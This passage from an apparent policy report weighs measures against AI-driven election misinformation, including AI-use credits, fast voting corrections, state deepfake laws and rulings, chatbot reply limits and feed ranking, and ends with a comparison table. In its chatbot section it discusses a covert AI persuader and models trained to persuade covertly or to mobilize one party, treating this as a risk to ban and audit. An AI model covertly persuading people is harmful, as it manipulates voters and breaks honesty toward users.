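More detailed credits could reduce such misunderstandings. LeeYouk describes a test feed in which creators list their sources, their reasons for using AI and the parts of an image it changed. Fifteen viewers used this information to judge posts about a conflict between the United States and Iran. They became more aware of partial edits, but they did not always trust what a picture showed, even when they approved of its disclosure. The sample is too small to show whether the credits improve discernment.

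Larger studies suggest a trade-off. LeeYouk cites research in which detailed notes about a news organization's use of AI led people to check sources more, as a defense against manipulation should, but reduced their trust and their subscriptions. The drop in subscriptions is a form of withdrawal.

### False voting information and election fakes

A voter misled about one fact, as in the fake withdrawal video from Ireland, may need only that fact corrected. The American fact-check results support this approach, because correcting a particular claim improved discernment and general tips did not. But that experiment measured belief in invented statements, not turnout, and Tulin and colleagues note that a false belief often keeps some influence after a correction.

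The correction also has to quickly reach the people who heard the falsehood. In a case like the New Hampshire robocalls, officials could try to get the list of numbers called and text only those voters. A national announcement might reach more of them, but it would worry millions who never heard the call. Because it would be wrong to withhold a correction from some voters to measure its effect, officials could instead randomly vary the wording or timing of a second reminder, then compare turnout in public records.

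American law has concentrated on fake depictions of candidates. Axios' *Voters face uneven AI deepfake protections* (2026) reported in August that 29 states had laws in effect on AI deepfakes in elections. Minnesota and Texas ban political deepfakes for a set period before an election, and Maryland bans them all year. The others require disclosure. These laws would often cover a fake video of a candidate withdrawing but not a plain text message with the wrong election date, which other election laws may cover.

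Courts have permanently blocked deepfake laws in California and Hawaii on free speech grounds. One of the California laws would have required platforms to remove candidate deepfakes that users reported close to an election, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge* (2025).

A Montana ruling shows how hard such a law is to write. A political committee had altered photographs of candidates on its flyers, for example by adding pride flags and preferred pronouns. Three candidates complained under the state's deepfake law, and the committee sued. On September 16, 2026, a federal court ruled that protecting elections is a compelling interest but that the law was not narrow enough, as AI Challenge Watch's *Accountability in State Government v. Knudsen* reports. The order is preliminary and protects only the committee and its treasurer, so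 Montana can still enforce the law against others.

In the label experiments, labels changed beliefs only slightly, which suggests that losing a disclosure rule may do voters little harm. Losing the power to remove a convincing fake the day before an election could matter more, because a correction might not arrive in time. A law limited to false statements about when, where and how to vote would restrict less speech than a general deepfake law, but the Montana ruling does not settle whether courts would uphold one.

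### Limits on chatbots and changes to feeds

Some measures change what reaches people without asking them to be more suspicious. A company or regulator could limit how much and how fast a chatbot writes in a political conversation. In the contest with elite debaters, such limits erased the AI's lead, but it was still about as persuasive as the debaters. A general limit would also shorten answers for people who want to understand a ballot measure.

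A ban on hidden persuasion would not burden honest users. The covert assistant's weak effect suggests that the ban would prevent little persuasion for now, but it would become more useful if developers trained models to persuade covertly or used them to mobilize one party's supporters. Velez and colleagues propose outside audits, which could help enforce the ban.

Moving hostile posts down in a feed looks safer than abandoning ranking altogether, because it reduced hostility on X without a clear loss of activity. A chronological feed reduced activity on Facebook and Instagram without clearly reducing polarization. But the week-long X experiment could have missed a small loss of political participation. The platform or its regulator would also have to decide which posts count as hostile, and a government could abuse that power to bury calls to protest.

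The table compares these measures by their likely effects on both harms.

| Measure | Harm targeted | Likely side effect on the other harm | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact-checks of particular claims | Belief in falsehoods that manipulators could use | Some doubt about true claims | Good for belief over a few days; little on action |
| General warnings and videos about AI fakes | Belief in fakes | More suspicion of real news, though not necessarily less reading | Moderate for suspicion; weak for withdrawal |
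| Tips that combine skepticism with trust in reliable news | Both | Possible misplaced trust in slanted outlets | One large American experiment |
| Warning that chatbots may persuade | Manipulation by chatbots | No clear loss of trust in AI; effect on accurate messages unknown | Two experiments on opinions; unclear for action |
| Labels on AI-made images and text | Belief in fakes | Less belief in true posts with labeled images; slightly less interest in labeled articles | Good for belief; weak for behavior |
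| Proof of origin for real images | Withdrawal through doubt | May help against fakes too, but could discredit real images without a record | Weak; mostly technical tests |
| Detailed production credits | Confusion about how AI was used | More checking, but possibly less trust and fewer subscriptions | Weak and mixed |
| Fast correction of voting information | Demobilization | Small if it reaches only those affected; wider alarm if it doesn't | Indirect, from fact-checks |
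| Limits on the length and speed of chatbot replies | Manipulation by chatbots | Less information for people who want it | One experiment on opinions; none on turnout |
| Moving hostile posts down in feeds | Polarization that might lead to mobilization | No clear loss of activity | One experiment lasting a week |
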